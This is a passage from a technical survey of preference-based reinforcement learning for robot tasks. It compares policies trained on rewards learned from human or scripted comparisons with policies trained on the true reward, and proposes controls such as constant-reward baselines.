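IQL, AWAC and CQL are offline reinforcement learning algorithms.

### Dividing the credit within a clip

The reward network has to divide a clip's total reward among its steps. Gao and colleagues use a gamble to show how this can go wrong. To adapt their example to the block and the drawer, suppose a throw lands in the drawer one time in ten, and a miss is worse than holding the block. The teacher labels four pairs of clips. Three of the pairs include a successful throw, which the teacher prefers each time, so successful throws are far more common in the labelled clips than in reality.

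The network can fit the labels for these wins by assigning high reward either to the landing or to the throw itself. Gao and colleagues found that in 500 runs, every fitted reward predicted all the labels correctly, but almost half overrated the gamble. A policy trained on such a reward may still hold the block, because the low reward for a miss also counts, but training has to overcome the misleadingly high reward for throwing.

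Their method, hindsight preference learning, has two steps:

1. While fitting the labels, it lets the reward of an action depend on what happened over the next five steps. A second network compresses those steps into a short code, $z$.
2. When it labels the rest of the data, it draws 20 codes that are typical of what follows that action and averages the rewards:

$$r(s,a)\approx\frac1{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20} r(s,a,z_i).$$

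Suppose the fitted reward for throwing is 1 if the block lands and −1 if it misses. If throws land 10% of the time, the average reward is $0.1\times1+0.9\times(-1)$, or −0.8. Holding, with a reward of 0, correctly scores higher. The codes come from unlabelled recordings, where throws land at their true rate. This corrects for an unrepresentative set of labelled clips, but it does not solve the lottery problem from Section 4 when the teacher makes no errors.

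Five steps is also a short time in a long task, so looking only that far ahead would miss the drop in Section 5's example of a loose grip. On Meta-World, looking further ahead improved success up to a point, after which results fluctuated and declined, probably because the network could not represent long futures accurately.

PAWS avoids dividing the credit at all. It learns an advantage function from the comparisons, adds up the advantages over each clip, and then imitates whole clips, giving more weight to better ones. Write $A(\tau)$ for the total advantage of clip $\tau$. The policy maximises

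$$\sum_{\tau}e^{A(\tau)/\lambda}\sum_{(s,a)\in\tau}\log\pi(a\mid s).$$

With $\lambda=1$, a clip with a total of 2 gets about 7.4 times the weight of a clip with a total of 0. If $\lambda$ is too large, the policy imitates good and bad clips alike, and if it is too small, the policy imitates only a few clips. Taranovic and colleagues therefore choose $\lambda$ by the effective number of clips, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, where $w$ is a clip's weight. If ten clips share nearly all the weight equally, the effective number is about 10, whatever the size of the dataset. On Meta-World they set the effective number to 10% of the data.

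With 500 labels, PAWS averaged 78% success over ten Meta-World skills. When the same kind of advantage function weighted individual steps instead, the average was 67% with a simple network and 63% with a transformer. The step-by-step version also got much worse as clips grew from one step to about 16, while PAWS was far more stable. The usual step-by-step use of a learned function evidently lost useful information in the labels.

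However, the test data suited this approach. The clips came from four policies of different skill, so each tended to be good or bad throughout. In a task with several stages, a clip may show a perfect grasp followed by a dropped plate, and PAWS gives both the same weight. Taranovic and colleagues name this as a limitation, and it would probably matter more on a table-setting task than on any of the ten skills they tested.

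They did not train an offline policy on the true reward. The nearest thing to an oracle policy is the SAC policy that supplied the scripted labels, which had learned from the true reward by practising in the simulator. It succeeded 95% of the time on average, but the shortfall of PAWS varied greatly between tasks:

| Task | PAWS with 500 labels | SAC policy that supplied the labels |
|---|---|---|
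| Window Close | 99% | 99% |
| Door Open | 98% | 100% |
| Peg Insert Side | 82% | 97% |
| Drawer Open | 75% | 91% |
| Lever Pull | 55% | 80% |
| Push Back | 53% | 97% |

Even among single skills, the shortfall ranges from nothing to 44 percentage points. We cannot attribute all of it to the labels, because SAC could interact with the environment for 120,000 to 910,000 steps, while PAWS had only recordings, three-quarters of them from weaker policies. Comparing PAWS with an offline policy trained on the same recordings with the true reward would separate the two causes. The PAWS figures are also the peak of each smoothed training curve. Someone without access to the true success rate would not know when to stop training, so results in practice could be lower.

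Ten people outside the research team each labelled 50 pairs for two of the tasks. With these labels, PAWS with the simple network succeeded 56% of the time on Button Press, compared with 82% with 50 scripted labels, and 86% of the time on Door Open, compared with 65%. Plain imitation changed by similar amounts, falling from 69% to 45% on Button Press and rising from 48% to 74% on Door Open. The differences may therefore come from the recordings as much as from the labels, so they do not show that human labels are worse than scripted ones for Button Press or better for Door Open.

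### A pen and two different oracles

The Adroit tasks use a simulated hand with 24 degrees of freedom. In the pen task, the hand has to rotate a pen. One dataset contains 25 human demonstrations, and the other mixes demonstrations with attempts by a policy trained to imitate them. Scores again run from 0 for a random policy to 100 for an expert.

DPPO first trains a network to predict which of two clips a person would prefer. It uses this network to label many more pairs from the recordings, and then trains the policy to act more like the winning clips than the losing ones. The distance between a policy $\pi$ and a clip $\sigma$ of $n$ steps is

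$$d(\pi,\sigma)=\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbb E_{\tilde a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)}\lVert\tilde a-a_t\rVert,$$

which is the average difference between the action the policy would take and the one in the recording. If the winning clip shows the fingers turning the pen and the losing clip shows them letting go, training reduces the distance to the turning movement relative to the distance to letting go. No reward is involved, so an error in how a reward network divides the credit cannot mislead the policy. The prediction network can still label pairs wrongly.

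On the pen task, DPPO scored well above the policies trained on the true reward in the same experiments. The figures from Gao and colleagues, who used the same collection of human labels, put this in a different light:

| | Human demonstrations | Mixed dataset |
|---|---|---|
| **DPPO experiments** | | |
| True reward with IQL | 53.8 | 51.3 |
| Preference Transformer with IQL | 53.0 | 42.9 |
| DPPO | 76.3 | 75.1 |
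| **Hindsight experiments** | | |
| True reward | 78.5 | 83.4 |
| Preference Transformer with IQL | 11.2 | 11.9 |
| Summed-reward model with IQL | 14.1 | 13.8 |
| Hindsight preference learning with IQL | 70.9 | 33.1 |

In its own experiments, DPPO scored more than 20 points higher on both datasets than the oracle, a policy trained on the true reward. It scored lower than the stronger true-reward baseline from Gao and colleagues, by 2 points on one dataset and 8 on the other. The oracle in DPPO's experiments also varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of about 37 points. DPPO's lead more likely came from a poorly trained oracle than from anything the hand learned from 100 comparisons that it could not learn from the true reward.

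The Preference Transformer results could lead a reader to the opposite error. Policies trained with the same reward model and the same algorithm, IQL, scored 53.0 on the human demonstrations in one set of experiments and 11.2 in the other. The two sets used different IQL settings, including network sizes. A reader who saw only the first set would conclude that the learned reward was almost as good as the true one, and a reader who saw only the second would conclude that it was nearly useless.

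On the human demonstrations, hindsight preference learning came within 8 points of the policy trained on the true reward, although its standard deviation was 23. On the mixed dataset, it fell 50 points short and did only slightly better than imitating the winning clips, which scored 31.1. When Gao and colleagues replaced IQL with AWAC, the hindsight method scored 44.7 on the human demonstrations and 36.4 on the mixed dataset. They list the same true-reward scores with both sets of results, so in at least one of the two comparisons, the true-reward policy was probably trained with a different algorithm from the hindsight policy.

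The hammer task is a poor test of the gap, because even the policies trained on the true reward scored below 2 out of 100. Gao and colleagues tested four Meta-World skills. With AWAC, the hindsight method succeeded 64% of the time on average, compared with 55% for the usual summed-reward model and 30% for imitating winning clips. The hindsight method therefore made better use of 500 labels, but they reported no policy trained on the true reward, so the size of the gap is unknown.

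### Four stages in a kitchen

Kitchen is the only multi-stage task in these experiments where we can compare preferences with the true reward. The robot earns the true reward only for completing stages. The recordings also contain two distracting tasks, turning on a burner and opening a hinged cabinet, that earn nothing.

The people who labelled the clips preferred the clip in which the robot completed more of the required stages in order. They broke ties by choosing the clip in which it completed fewer distracting tasks, and any remaining ties by choosing the one in which it was working on another required stage. This last rule gives credit for unfinished work, which the true reward does not, so the labels could guide learning in a way that the true reward could not, as with the human labels for the ant robot in 2017.

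The table gives average scores for Kitchen, with the pen and locomotion tasks for comparison:

| | Kitchen | Pen | Locomotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward with IQL | 54.7 | 52.6 | 82.7 |
| Preference Transformer with IQL | 44.1 | 48.0 | 67.8 |
| True reward with CQL | 11.8 | 43.3 | 85.1 |
| Preference Transformer with CQL | 13.2 | 25.0 | 62.2 |
| DPPO | 51.0 | 75.7 | 78.8 |

The fairest comparison uses the same policy algorithm with both rewards. With IQL, policies trained on the learned reward achieved 81% of the true-reward score on Kitchen and 82% on locomotion. In this one set of experiments, the relative gap was not noticeably larger for a task with four stages than for tasks that involve only running or hopping.

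Three things weaken that result. There were only two Kitchen datasets with five runs on each, and scores with the learned reward had standard deviations of about 12 points. The CQL comparison tells us nothing useful about the gap, because CQL hardly learned the task from either reward. Most importantly, no method achieved much more than half an expert's score. If each stage earns the same reward, the robot typically completed about two of the four stages. The gap on the last two stages, where small errors would have accumulated, remains almost untested.

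The choice of algorithm mattered much more than the source of the reward. Switching from IQL to CQL while training on the true reward lowered the Kitchen score by 43 points, whereas keeping IQL and switching to a learned reward lowered it by 11.

DPPO scored 51.0 on Kitchen, while IQL trained on the true reward scored 54.7. DPPO was 9 points behind on one dataset and 2 points ahead on the other. Because DPPO doesn't use a reward, it has no exact counterpart trained on the true one, and the gap could reflect how it trains policies as much as the limits of the preference labels. In *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning*, the learned reward led to a higher score on Kitchen than the true reward, so which one does better may depend on the implementation.

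DPPO needs many unlabelled recordings in addition to its 100 comparisons. Taranovic and colleagues tested it without those recordings. With 500 labels, DPPO succeeded 9% of the time on Sweep Into and 1% on Peg Insert Side, while PAWS succeeded 74% and 82% of the time. The small number of labels in the Kitchen experiment therefore understates how much data DPPO requires.

### Asking about one quality at a time

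Judging which of two attempts is better gets harder as tasks get longer. Suppose one robot carries toast to a plate with its gripper fingers, which is unhygienic, and another uses a spatula but drops the toast. Two people could reasonably disagree about which did better, and the same person might answer differently on different days. Each answer also gives the learner no indication of whether the choice was based on hygiene or the drop.

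Torne and colleagues let people compare two full attempts on several named qualities, such as speed, smoothness and hygiene. A single network learns a separate reward for each. For a quality described by the words $l$, the total reward of an attempt with observations $o_1,\ldots,o_T$ is

$$r(\tau,l)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}g(o_{1:t},l).$$

The Bradley-Terry loss is the same as before, but adds a term for each quality the person answered about. Because $g$ takes the whole history as input, the reward can depend on the order of events, as the green-light task in Section 5 requires.

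The policy then learns by imitation, with the rewards as an extra input:

1. The program calculates a reward for every recorded attempt on each quality.
2. It rescales the rewards so that, for each quality, 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it.
3. The policy learns to reproduce each attempt when given that attempt's scores. It sees that an attempt with a low score for hygiene used the fingers, and that one with a high score used the spatula.
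4. When the robot is in use, a person requests high scores, and the policy acts as it would in an attempt that earned them.

The method keeps bad attempts because they show the policy what low scores look like. But the policy has little data to guide it when asked for a score far above any in the recordings, so someone has to choose suitable values. The program can repeat the whole procedure with new attempts and comparisons, and the named qualities can change too. While the robot was learning to fold shorts, early answers were mostly about whether each fold happened at all, and later ones were about wrinkles and the final alignment.

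### Bread first, then the can

In the simulated object-rearrangement task, the robot has to put bread and then a can into the correct boxes, without dropping either. The recordings include attempts in the wrong order and attempts with drops, so complete successes are rare. Torne and colleagues report the following results, with standard errors over three runs:

| Method | What the policy learns from | Success |
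|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Recordings only | 4% ± 2 |
| Imitation with successful attempts added | Success labels | 9% ± 5 |
| Advantage conditioning | Success labels and time taken | 17% ± 6 |
| Weighted regression | Rewards learned by the freeform method | 18% ± 8 |
| Overall preference, 70 answers | One answer for each of 70 pairs | 73% ± 4 |
| Overall preference, 350 answers | One answer for each of 350 pairs | 79% ± 6 |
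| Freeform preferences | Five answers for each of 70 pairs | 84% ± 9 |

Most of the improvement over success labels came from using preferences of any kind. Overall preferences raised success from 17% to 73% or 79%. Naming the qualities added 5 to 11 points, but the error ranges overlap, so three runs are too few to show that it helped on this task. Policies trained on overall preferences usually arranged the objects correctly but failed by dropping them from too high, which suggests that a single overall answer did not make clear how much drops mattered.

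The weighted-regression result is perhaps the most informative in the table. Weighted regression uses the same learned rewards as the freeform method, but averages them over the five qualities and gives better attempts more weight in imitation. It succeeded only 18% of the time, compared with 84% when the policy took the rewards as inputs. From the weighted-regression result alone, we might have concluded that the learned rewards were poor.

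PAWS weights clips in a similar way and did well on single skills. Here, each weight covered a whole attempt, which could include both a perfect placement of the bread and a dropped can. The weights may also have been too even. Taranovic and colleagues adjust $\lambda$ to avoid this, but the formula in the freeform experiments has no such setting. With nearly equal weights, weighted regression becomes plain imitation, which succeeded 4% of the time. The experiments do not test either explanation.

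The second simulated task tests whether a policy can combine qualities from different recordings. A robot has to put a nut on the right-hand peg quickly, but all the fast recordings use the left-hand peg. With 100 compared pairs, the freeform policy succeeded every time, while policies trained on overall preferences succeeded 89% to 95% of the time. The main difference was speed, with the freeform policy taking about 35% less time. It had learned speed from the fast recordings and the correct peg from the others.

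When Torne and colleagues asked the same policies to use the left-hand peg instead, the freeform policy again succeeded every time. The policies trained on overall preferences also put the nut on the left-hand peg 96% to 97% of the time, although Torne and colleagues present this ability to change goals as specific to their method. Because there are only two pegs, asking the policies trained on overall preferences for a low score may be enough to make them choose the other one.

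### Four tasks on a real arm

The real-robot results show a much larger benefit from naming the qualities. Each figure is an average over 20 trials:

| Task | Parts of the task | Freeform preferences | Overall preference, more answers | Imitation with successful attempts added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | Put it in the requested bowl | 81% | 19% | 29% |
| Toast | Lift it from a tray and put it on a plate | 70% | 10% | 30% |
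| Shorts | Make three folds | 55% | 30% | 25% |
| Table | Place two plates, cutlery and a cup | 94% | 77% | 65% |

Freeform preferences average 75%, and the next-best method, imitation with successful attempts added, averages 37%. The cube task exaggerates the difference, because a policy cannot use a single question about overall quality to learn which of three bowls someone will later request. A policy that chose at random would be right about a third of the time. Without the cube task, the difference is still large, at 73% to 40%.

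The table task has the most objects to place but had the highest success rate, 94%, so success did not simply fall as the number of stages rose. Part of the reason is probably that the score includes partial credit for correctly placed items. The standard error for the task is 2 percentage points, but 20 trials scored only as success or failure would give about 5 points at that success rate. The 94% therefore probably does not mean that the robot set 94% of tables perfectly.

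The shorts are a better test of dependent stages. If the three folds were independent and equally likely to succeed, 55% success on the whole task would mean 82% per fold, and 30% would mean 67%. The freeform method's 25-point lead on the whole task would then be about 15 points per fold. The comparison is not quite even, because matching the number of individual answers for the shorts would have cost too much. The people giving overall preferences supplied 1,336 answers, although they spent more time on them than the people giving freeform preferences spent on theirs.

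Torne and colleagues found that people gave freeform answers about 1.85 times as fast as single answers. This was because they gave several freeform answers each time they viewed a pair. In the toast task, people gave 1,477 answers about 295 pairs, covering 41 differently worded qualities. For the other three tasks, the researchers fixed the list of qualities in advance, so most of the real-robot evidence supports asking about several qualities more than it supports letting people come up with their own.

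### Which true reward to compare with

The freeform experiments show a gain over success labels, but it is unclear whether success labels count as the true reward. If the final test is whether the robot succeeds, a reward for success is the true reward in the sense used since Section 1. Advantage conditioning trains on such a reward and learns its policy in the same way as the freeform method. On that reading, its policy is an oracle policy, and the policy trained on preferences beats it by 67 points on object rearrangement.

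It would be a very weak oracle, though. Advantage conditioning gives a reward of −1 for every step and a further −100 for a failed attempt. A network learns to predict the total reward from each moment to the end of the attempt, and the policy takes the change in this prediction as an input. In principle, this can locate a mistake. If the arm is 30 steps from a likely success, the prediction is about −30, and it falls sharply when the arm drops the can. But the network can learn the value of being close to success only from attempts that succeeded, and the recordings contain few of these. When nearly every attempt fails, a good placement of the bread and a bad one both lead to the same penalty.

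A dense true reward would avoid this problem. For object rearrangement, the five named qualities were the order, the placement of each object and whether either one fell, which together describe success almost completely. The position of both objects is available in the simulator, so an engineer could turn these qualities into a reward function with a few lines of code. The useful experiment would be to train the same reward-conditioned policy on these five exact rewards, with the same recordings. A success rate of about 84% would mean that learning the rewards from comparisons had not reduced performance, while a rate of 98% would mean that it had. The present results cannot distinguish between these two outcomes.

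Another option is to reward progress through the task. Torne and colleagues place several recent reward models in this group, including Robometer (2026), which learns from comparisons of trajectories. In their view, such models neglect how the robot performs the task. An arm that carries a plate to the right place but lets go a few centimetres too high has made nearly all the possible progress, but it may break the plate. The policies trained on success labels had a related problem on the real table. They learned to put items in the right places but often dropped the plates. A progress reward would need either a large penalty for drops or a separate measure of how carefully the robot handles objects.

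The freeform rewards may also help identify where a long attempt went well. In one recorded table setting, they rose around when the robot placed the corresponding items. The reward learned from overall preferences instead spiked near the end, when the robot had not completed anything important. This is a single example, but it fits the results on the toast and table-setting tasks, where collecting more answers about overall quality did not match the performance of the freeform method.

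Only the Adroit and Kitchen experiments here measure the gap between policies trained on a reward learned from preferences and policies trained on the true reward. Taranovic and colleagues provide an informal upper bound, and Torne and colleagues show large gains over success labels and, on the real arm, over a single overall preference. Kitchen is therefore the only evidence here on whether preferences can match the true reward when several stages must succeed in order, and even the policies trained on the true reward completed only about half of that task.

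## Whether a match on a benchmark shows that the reward was learned

Even if the preference-trained policy had matched the true-reward policy on all four stages of Kitchen, this would not have proved that the network learned the reward. The scripted teacher might have been more reliable than any person. The recordings might have led to a good policy whatever the reward was, or the score might have been too coarse to show a difference.

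### Teachers that make mistakes

Most of the matches so far came from a scripted teacher that never errs. *B-Pref* adds errors to such a teacher, one kind at a time. Its teacher looks up the true rewards of two clips and then answers in four steps:

1. If both clips have a total reward below a threshold, it skips the question.
2. If the two totals are closer than a second threshold, it calls a tie.
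3. Otherwise it picks a winner at random, using the probability below.
4. With probability $\epsilon$, it then gives the opposite answer.

For clips of $H$ steps, the probability in step 3 is

$$P(\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\beta\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}\left[r(s^1_t,a^1_t)-r(s^2_t,a^2_t)\right]\right)}.$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model with two additions, the rationality constant $\beta$ from Section 1 and a discount $\gamma$ that gives earlier steps less weight. With $\gamma=0.9$, the last ten steps of a 25-step clip have 70% of the weight. Suppose the block is in the drawer for the first 15 steps of one clip and the last 10 steps of another, and each such step earns 1. The true totals are 15 and 10, but the short-sighted teacher's weighted totals are 2.8 and 6.5, so it prefers the worse clip.

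Lee and colleagues set both thresholds at 10% of the current policy's average reward per clip. If that average is 25, the teacher calls a tie whenever two clips' rewards are within 2.5 of each other. Both thresholds therefore rise as the policy improves.

They trained PEBBLE and Preference PPO with six teachers on Walker-walk, Quadruped-walk, Button Press and Sweep Into, with ten runs each:

| Teacher | Setting | Performance relative to the true-reward baseline |
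|---|---|---|
| Error-free | $\beta\to\infty$, $\gamma=1$, $\epsilon=0$ | Fairly good |
| Skips questions | Skips if both clips are poor | Fairly good, and better than error-free on Quadruped |
| Calls ties | Ties if the clips are close | Fairly good, and better than error-free on Quadruped |
| Noisy | $\beta=1$ | Often poor |
| Makes mistakes | $\epsilon=0.1$ | Often poor |
| Short-sighted | $\gamma=0.9$ | Not singled out in their discussion |

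The baselines, SAC and PPO trained on the true reward, also began with PEBBLE's exploration phase. This removes the doubt that Section 2 raised about the original PEBBLE comparison.

Allowing ties may help because an error-free teacher otherwise has to pick a winner even when two clips are almost equal, and the network then learns to separate them. A tie indicates that the difference is small, which a ranking alone cannot show.

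Random mistakes are a serious problem when the number of labels is fixed, but collecting more labels can correct them. If a teacher gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, asking the same question five times and taking the majority answer cuts the error rate to below 1%. This doesn't work for the short-sighted teacher, who would give the same wrong answer all five times, because systematic errors change what the labels measure.

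The noisy teacher's error rate also varies by task, because it depends on the scale of the rewards. If two clips differ by 0.5 in total reward, the teacher prefers the better one 62% of the time. If all the rewards were multiplied by ten, it would do so 99.3% of the time. A method that works with this teacher on one task may therefore not have handled much noise.

Lee and colleagues also tried softening the labels, much as Christiano and colleagues did by assuming that 10% of answers are random. This helped only marginally on Walker with 500 labels from the teacher that makes mistakes.

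### When annotators disagree

A large project would probably collect its labels from many people, who make different kinds of errors. *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (Xue, An and colleagues, 2023) simulated this with 100 scripted annotators per task. Each annotator had its own rationality constant (1, 5 or infinite), discount (between 0.8 and 1), mistake rate (up to 20%) and threshold for ties. A randomly chosen annotator answered each question.

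With an imperfect group of teachers, PEBBLE's return on Walker-walk fell to roughly half of the about 1,000 it reached with an error-free teacher. On Quadruped-walk, it failed to learn a usable policy. The same algorithm on the same task can therefore match the oracle with one perfect teacher but fall far short with an imperfect group.

Xue and colleagues recovered much of the loss by changing the reward network. Their network turns each state and action into a probability distribution over a short code, then computes the reward from that code. A strong penalty keeps every distribution close to the same standard bell curve, so contradictory labels affect the rewards less. When several networks disagree, those whose distributions are further from the standard one count for more. On Cheetah-run, the return was about 200 with a penalty strength of 1, about 400 with 10, and nearly 600 with 100.

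With this change, PEBBLE performed almost as well on Walker-walk, Button Press and Hammer as it did with error-free labels. The paper calls that error-free result the "oracle", so the experiments measure recovery from bad labels, not the gap to a policy trained on the true reward. All 100 annotators also label according to the same true reward, so they differ only in the errors they make, whereas real people might disagree about whether the arm should be fast or gentle.

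### Human labels that contradict the reward

Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested both simulated noise and human labels in offline training in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*. Their method first learns from unlabelled recordings how each action affects the states that follow. This produces a family of policies, each identified by a list of numbers. The method then uses the comparisons to select one policy and fine-tune the networks.

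On four Quadruped tasks with 2,000 scripted comparisons, the average return declined only gradually as the share of corrupted labels rose to 20%, and it stayed above that of every competing preference-based method. Performance fell clearly once the share approached half.

The human labels came from the Adroit pen task, with 100 comparisons for each of two datasets. Yang and colleagues checked these labels against the true reward, and the result is startling:

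| | Human demonstrations | Mixed dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Labels that contradict the true reward | 60% | 55% |
| Score of Yang and colleagues' method | 70.2 | 89.0 |
| Score of LiRE, another method, with the same labels | 4.5 | 14.4 |

With 100 labels, coin tosses would contradict the true reward about 50% of the time, give or take 5 points. These labels were therefore no better than coin tosses at identifying which clip had the higher true reward. Yet the policies scored 70.2 and 89.0. In the hindsight experiments in Section 7, policies trained on the true reward scored 78.5 and 83.4 on the same task, so a reader comparing the two sets of scores might conclude that learning from preferences had matched training on the true reward.

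There are at least two possible explanations. People may have judged the hand's decisions instead of its summed reward, so their answers could be useful even when they contradict the reward. Or the policy may have learned mostly from the recordings. For the pen task, Yang and colleagues added a component called FlowBC, where "BC" stands for behaviour cloning, which means imitating recorded actions. Retraining with the 100 labels replaced by actual coin tosses would help to decide between these explanations. If the scores stayed near 70 and 89, that would mean the labels had contributed almost nothing. The published comparison on the pen task includes neither this control nor a policy trained on the true reward.

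### Recordings that make the reward unnecessary

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, ran this kind of control on the D4RL datasets. They replaced every reward in the recordings with zero, or with the dataset's average reward, and trained policies as usual. The figures below are average returns over three runs with advantage-weighted regression, an offline algorithm that imitates recorded actions and gives more weight to those that turned out better than expected:

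| Dataset | True reward | Average reward everywhere | Zero everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 |
| Hopper, replay | 1,046 | 1,127 | 955 |
| Half-cheetah, medium | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 |
| Small maze | 104 | 57 | 55 |
| Medium maze | 135 | 31 | 35 |

Setting every reward to zero hardly changed performance on Hopper and Half-cheetah. No action then turns out better than expected, so all actions get equal weight and the algorithm becomes plain imitation. Imitating recordings of a robot that hops fairly well produces a robot that does the same. The maze recordings, however, show a ball rolling to one random place after another, so imitation produces aimless rolling, and only the reward can specify the goal.

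Shin and colleagues also trained policies on rewards learned from scripted comparisons. They report these scores on a scale from 0 for a random policy to 100 for the true reward. Converting the average-reward results to the same scale gives:

| Dataset | Average reward everywhere | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 104 | 94 |
| Hopper, replay | 108 | 98 |
| Half-cheetah, medium | 97 | 103 |
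| Small maze | 13 | 94 |
| Medium maze | −16 | 86 |

The learned reward scored 94 on both Hopper and the small maze, but the middle column shows that the maze score is better evidence that the reward was learned. On Hopper, the learned reward did worse than no reward information, while on the maze it accounted for nearly the whole score. The maze policies needed only 10 to 15 comparisons.

This also weakens a result from Section 1, where policies in Franka Kitchen did better with a learned reward than with the true one. Shin and colleagues again found that learned rewards did better than the true one on Kitchen. But policies trained on the true reward scored only 0.3 on each of the three Kitchen datasets, the same as policies trained on a reward of zero. When the reward makes so little difference, doing better than the true reward is not evidence that the true reward was learned.

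### Why wrong rewards can work

Some policies trained on wrong rewards do better than the recordings, so imitation cannot be the full explanation. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 agents with five offline algorithms. They used the true reward and three wrong ones: zero, random numbers between 0 and 1, and the true reward with its sign reversed. On several Hopper and Walker datasets, two of the algorithms, ATAC and PSPI, generally produced good policies from all three wrong rewards, and in a few cases these policies outperformed those trained on the true reward.

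The explanation combines the pessimism described in Section 3 with the way the recordings end. Each recording of Hopper, a one-legged robot, stops when the robot falls, so a pessimistic algorithm treats what follows a fall as unknown and avoids falling. The recordings in which the robot stays upright longest also tend to have the highest returns. A policy that only tries to stay in situations that the recordings cover therefore learns to hop.

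Li and colleagues prove a general version of this. Write $\tilde J$ for the return under the wrong reward. A sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves

$$\max_\pi\ \tilde J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \pi\ \text{staying within the recorded states and actions}.$$

If every policy that nearly solves this problem has a true return within $\varepsilon$ of the best, the trained policy's true return will also be within about $\varepsilon$ of the best. The wrong reward does little harm because the data have already ruled out most bad policies.

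The effect disappears when there are many different ways to stay within the data. All the Half-cheetah recordings, good or bad, are 1,000 steps long, so avoiding an early end does not favour the good ones. The algorithms trained on wrong rewards did no better than imitation in most Half-cheetah cases. On the replay datasets for Hopper and Walker, which mix many kinds of behaviour, policies trained on wrong rewards generally did worse than those trained on the true one.

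The results on 15 Meta-World tasks are more relevant to the drawer task. Each dataset contained 10 attempts by a competent scripted controller and 100 by the same controller with random noise added to its actions. Failed attempts stopped after 500 steps, while successful ones ended with a signal that the algorithms treat as lasting for ever, so staying within the data favours success. ATAC and PSPI with wrong rewards generally succeeded at least as often as plain imitation, and clearly more often on tasks such as pushing an object and inserting a peg. They did worse than imitation on a few tasks, including opening a drawer, but so did the same algorithms with the true reward.

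A pessimistic algorithm can beat plain imitation without a useful reward, so a preference-trained policy that beats imitation may do so because of the algorithm. Imitation is therefore only a partial substitute for a control trained on a constant reward. For this reason, Yang and colleagues avoided D4RL's locomotion datasets in their main experiments and used recordings of agents that had explored without a task.

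This problem affects PEBBLE's matches much less because its agents learn by acting in the simulator. With a constant reward and episodes of fixed length, every policy earns the same return, so there is nothing to learn. But when episodes vary in length, a constant reward can change which policy is best, as in Section 1. Shin and colleagues cite earlier work which found that a constant reward of 1 or −1 was often enough for an agent to imitate a trained policy.

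### How much of the score comes from the reward

Suppose the oracle policy scores 80, the preference-trained policy scores 76 and a policy trained on a constant reward scores 74. The preference-trained policy has 95% of the oracle's score, which sounds like a near match. But the true reward adds only 6 points to what the algorithm achieves without it, and the learned reward adds 2. The share of the true reward's contribution that the learned reward recovers is

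$$\frac{J(\pi_{\text{pref}})-J(\pi_{\text{const}})}{J(\pi_{\text{oracle}})-J(\pi_{\text{const}})}=\frac{76-74}{80-74}=\frac13.$$

This is the normalised score from Section 1 with the constant-reward policy in place of the random one. Using a random policy that scores 10 as the baseline would give 66/70, or 94%.

The new measure is unreliable when the denominator is small. If each of the three averages has a standard error of 2 points, the 2-point difference between the preference-trained and constant-reward policies has a standard error of 2.8, so the true share could easily be zero or close to one. On Hopper, where the constant reward did better than the true one, the share is meaningless, and it makes sense to choose another task.

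Li and colleagues suggest a score that identifies such tasks in advance. It is the best return divided by the gap between that return and the lowest return from training on any of the three wrong rewards. If the best return is 80 and the lowest is 74, the score is 80/6, or about 13. If the lowest is 20, the score is 80/60, or about 1.3. A high score means that the task is a poor test of a learned reward's quality.

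### What the score can hide

The success rate is the same for all policies that always succeed. If two policies put the block in the drawer every time, but one takes 60 steps and the other 190, both score 100%, even though their true returns in Section 1's example would be −60 and −190. *B-Pref* and the original PEBBLE experiments report success rates for manipulation, so policies that match there could still differ in speed or smoothness. Reporting the true return or the time to success as well would reveal such a difference.

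Small numbers of runs can hide differences too. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 10 points, five runs of each method give a 95% confidence interval of about ±15 points for the difference between them. The experiment will then almost always find no significant difference unless the real gap is large. To show that two policies match, an experimenter should state beforehand the largest gap, in either direction, that would still count as a match, and then show that the whole interval lies within those limits. Narrowing the interval to ±5 points takes about 30 runs of each method.

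In *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues reported the interquartile mean of ten runs, which is the average after leaving out the best and worst quarters. This prevents one lucky run from inflating the result, but it can also hide failures. If eight runs succeed every time and two never succeed, the ordinary mean is 80% and the interquartile mean is 100%. The failed runs matter to the comparison because Christiano and colleagues found that training on preferences was less stable than training on the true reward. The appendix to *B-Pref* also gives ordinary means.

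A weak oracle policy can make a learned reward look better than it is, as probably happened in the DPPO experiments with the pen. A less obvious case is Yang and colleagues' result on Quadruped, where their preference method averaged 826 with 2,000 comparisons and the best of five methods that used the true reward averaged 619. Those five used 10,000 true rewards only to select a policy from a family they had already learned, whereas the preference method also fine-tuned its networks for the task. In a separate test with longer clips, fine-tuning raised the preference method's average from 663 to 847. A fair comparison would give the oracle policy the same fine-tuning, guided by the true reward.

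### A sound comparison

Each row of the table below removes one of these explanations for a match:

| Part of the experiment | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| An oracle policy with the same algorithm, steps, exploration phase and tuning effort | The baseline was weak |
| A policy trained on a constant reward, with everything else unchanged | The recordings or the algorithm produced the score |
| Several label budgets, with training continued to a plateau | The match depended on when training stopped, or the gap came from a shortage of labels |
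| Human and scripted labels for the same clips | The match depended on a teacher that reads the true reward |
| A fresh policy trained on the finished reward | The reward worked only for the policy that was training while it changed |

An experimenter can tune the policy trained on the true reward by its true return, but someone who has to learn a reward from preferences can't measure true return. The experimenter should therefore choose the preference-trained policy's settings using something that person would have, such as the learned reward's accuracy on held-out comparisons. Otherwise the true reward influences the preference-trained policy through the choice of settings.

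Training with several label budgets helps to distinguish a permanent gap from a temporary one. Suppose the oracle policy scores 80 and the preference-trained policy scores 60, 70, 75 and 76 with 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 labels. The curve is levelling off below the oracle, so more labels of the same kind will probably not close the gap. If the scores were 60, 67, 73 and 78, the curve would still be rising and the experiment should continue. Each run has to plateau before its score is compared, because a flaw in the learned reward may not show until the policy starts to exploit it.

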